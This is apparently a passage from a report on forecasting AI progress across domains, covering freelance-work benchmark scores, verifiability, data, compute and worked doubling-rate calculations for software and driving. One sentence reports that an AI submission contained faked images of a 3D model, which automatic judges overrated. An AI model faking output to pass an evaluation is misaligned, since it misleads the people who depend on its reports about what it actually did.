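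Paid freelance work is a good test of the claim about extrapolation. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis. People compare each AI submission with a professional's work and decide whether a paying client would accept it. *Remote Labor Index* reported that the highest acceptance rate at launch, in October 2025, was 2.5%, and described performance as "near the floor".

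Claude Opus 4.6 then raised the record to 4.17%. A forecaster who dated that score to the model's release in February 2026 and kept adding the same number of points each month would have predicted about 6% for July. Assuming steady growth in the odds of success, which allows for the floor at 0%, would have given about 8%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the actual record was 16.1%, set by Claude Fable 5.

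So even the better extrapolation was only half the true value, as Erdil would expect. But the second-best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 8.3%, almost exactly on the trend, so the forecast missed because of one model, Fable 5. That model also had unusual advantages. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, while the others could spend $50. All three new models used a second AI agent that checked the work and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 attempted only 218 of the 240 projects, but it would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the rest.

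Erdil's argument works better as a warning than as a rival forecast, because his method produced no number for freelance work. When a score is below about 5%, a sensible forecaster gives a very wide range rather than concluding that progress will be slow.

### Why some areas stay ahead

Lasting causes justify less shrinkage, but a lasting disadvantage does not always slow progress. In mid-2025, METR estimated that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but were doubling about as fast, so computer use was staying roughly two years behind. Driving was improving much more slowly. A forecaster should check whether each cause affects an area's current level or its rate of improvement.

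Forecasters can also easily count a cause twice. If developers have favoured coding for three years, coding's past pace already includes the effect, so forecasters should assume higher persistence, not a faster pace. A forecast should go beyond an area's past rate only if the cause changes, such as when developers turn to a neglected area.

The cause of progress that researchers mention most is automatic checking, which makes training by trial and error easier. The AI researcher Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easy its answers are to verify. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good answer is, checking takes seconds, a computer can check many answers at once, the check closely tracks quality, and answers can be ranked from worse to better. Mathematics and coding have most of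 these properties.

The 2026 evidence partly supports the idea that progress is faster where answers are easy to check. The three measures on which Epoch AI found a speed-up rely mostly on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, showed none, even though its answers are also easy to check. It asks models to write machine learning code, and a program scores the results. Epoch AI attributes the lack of a speed-up to developers not having trained models for WeirdML's unusual conditions, which allow only five attempts and no outside tools. If so, automatic checking makes fast progress possible, but developers still have to choose to pursue it. WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up could also have gone undetected.

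Gains in checkable areas can spill over into others, which would close the gap. Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, notes that habits such as noticing a mistake and trying again are useful in almost any task. She expected developers to find automatic checks for some more areas, and thought that small hand-made sets of examples might then be enough elsewhere. Epoch AI has recently tested models on tasks that need human judges. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had models do Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and planning research, and the best two scored 65% on average in October. A month later, after newer models had come out, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees.

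Using AI to judge such work does not yet solve the problem. When the Center for AI Safety tried automatic judges on the freelance projects, the judges overrated Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5 and GPT-5.5 by a factor of nearly three, according to 新智元. One submission contained faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could detect only by opening the model itself.

The evidence that training data affects progress consists more of examples than of measurements. Founder Collective, an investment firm summarising Wei's ideas, contrasts translation between the world's 50 most common languages, which AI does well, with translation of Tlingit, a native language of Alaska and north-western Canada with little written text. The slow progress on predicting RNA shapes up to 2024 has a similar explanation. Erdil thinks data matters less, because he believes AI already has as much data for most tasks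 as a person sees in a lifetime. Where data is scarce, the disadvantage lasts until someone pays to collect more, so forecasters can watch for that spending.

The computing power used in an area may be its least durable advantage. Toner notes that automatic grading makes computing power the main limit on how long developers can train, but this kind of training uses it inefficiently. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which wrote about 12,000 tokens (short pieces of text) for each competition problem. If the only feedback is right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit of information from all those tokens, whereas ordinary text carries about three bits per token. Progress that relies on ever more of this training will slow when spending can't keep growing at the same rate.

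Models also score higher when they can use more computing during a test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each task in its main cybersecurity tests. AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that without the limit, the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. In a simulated attack on a company network, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and judged that performance would have kept improving with more.

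The effect of commercial effort is clearest in differences between companies. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that, in most generations, Anthropic's models had done better at software than their general ability predicted. Their weakness in mathematics, however, may be fading. OpenAI has the reverse profile. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics on Epoch AI's scales, but 164 in software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. In November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's successor was still weak at software engineering. These cases suggest that companies' strengths and weaknesses largely persist, but not completely.

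These figures can't show whether the field as a whole is improving faster in mathematics than in software. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method rescales each area's index to match the general one, which removes any difference in growth. Companies' priorities also affect which areas anyone measures. Kan and his co-authors left government and real estate out of their benchmark because they wanted the areas where advanced AI is most valuable, so an average based on such tests will overstate the rate of progress across the whole economy.

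A good explanation for past progress may improve a forecast very little, especially if the forecaster has to predict the cause as well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time alone with forecasts based on how much of a product had been made, a well-known cause of falling costs. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

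### Software and driving, worked through

Published rates of progress in comparable units exist for four areas. The mathematics and driving rates come from METR's 2025 study. AISI calculated the software rate from METR's data and measured the cybersecurity rate itself in February 2026.

| Area | Doubling time | Doublings a year |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 3 months | 4.0 |
| Software | 4.2 months | 2.86 |
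| Cybersecurity | 4.7 months | 2.55 |
| Driving (Tesla) | 20 months | 0.6 |
| Average | | 2.5 |

The first three measure the length of the tasks that AI completes, and the last measures how long the car drives between failures. Suppose a forecaster in December 2026 wants to predict how much AI will improve at software and driving by December 2027. With a persistence of 0.2, she expects 2.5 + 0.2 × (0.6 − 2.5) = 2.12 doublings for driving, or 4.3-fold growth.

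| Growth over one year | Software | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Own past pace | 7.2-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Forecast with persistence of 0.2 | 5.9-fold | 4.3-fold |
| Forecast with persistence of 0.8 | 6.9-fold | 2.0-fold |

The choice of persistence hardly changes the forecast for software, which was already growing at close to the average pace, but it more than doubles the forecast for driving.

To find the range for software, she can set *K* to one doubling a year, roughly the difference between the pace METR measured since 2019 and the pace since 2023. With a two-year record, the typical error after one year is √(1 + 1/2) = 1.22 doublings, a factor of about 2.3 either way. The forecast of 6.9-fold then becomes a range of 3-fold to 16-fold, which covers both software forecasts. For driving, Farmer and Lafond's link between speed and shocks gives a *K* of about half a doubling, so the typical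 error is about 0.6 doublings. The two driving forecasts are 1.14 doublings apart, nearly twice the typical error, so she has to decide which persistence to use.

The causes support the higher figure, because a driving system learns partly on real roads, where attempts are slow and failures are dangerous, and neither is likely to change within a year. The formula for persistence also supports it. The four rates have a variance of 2.0, of which noise accounts for *K*²/*m* = 0.5 (using a *K* of 1 for every area), so the real share is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75.

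Without driving, though, the variance of the other three areas is 0.58, and the same calculation gives a persistence of 0.14. Almost all the evidence for lasting differences comes from the gap between driving and the three digital areas, and the differences among those three could be mostly noise. It therefore makes more sense to shrink the software forecast towards the digital average of 3.1 doublings. With a persistence of 0.2, that gives 3.08 doublings, or 8.5-fold growth, which is more than either forecast in the table.

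Four rates is a small sample, and some of them are already old. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded AISI's cybersecurity trend within months of the February estimate, and the figure for driving describes one company's system in 2025. A forecaster with newer data should update the rates first, because a new estimate of the average would change the software forecast more than any choice of persistence would.
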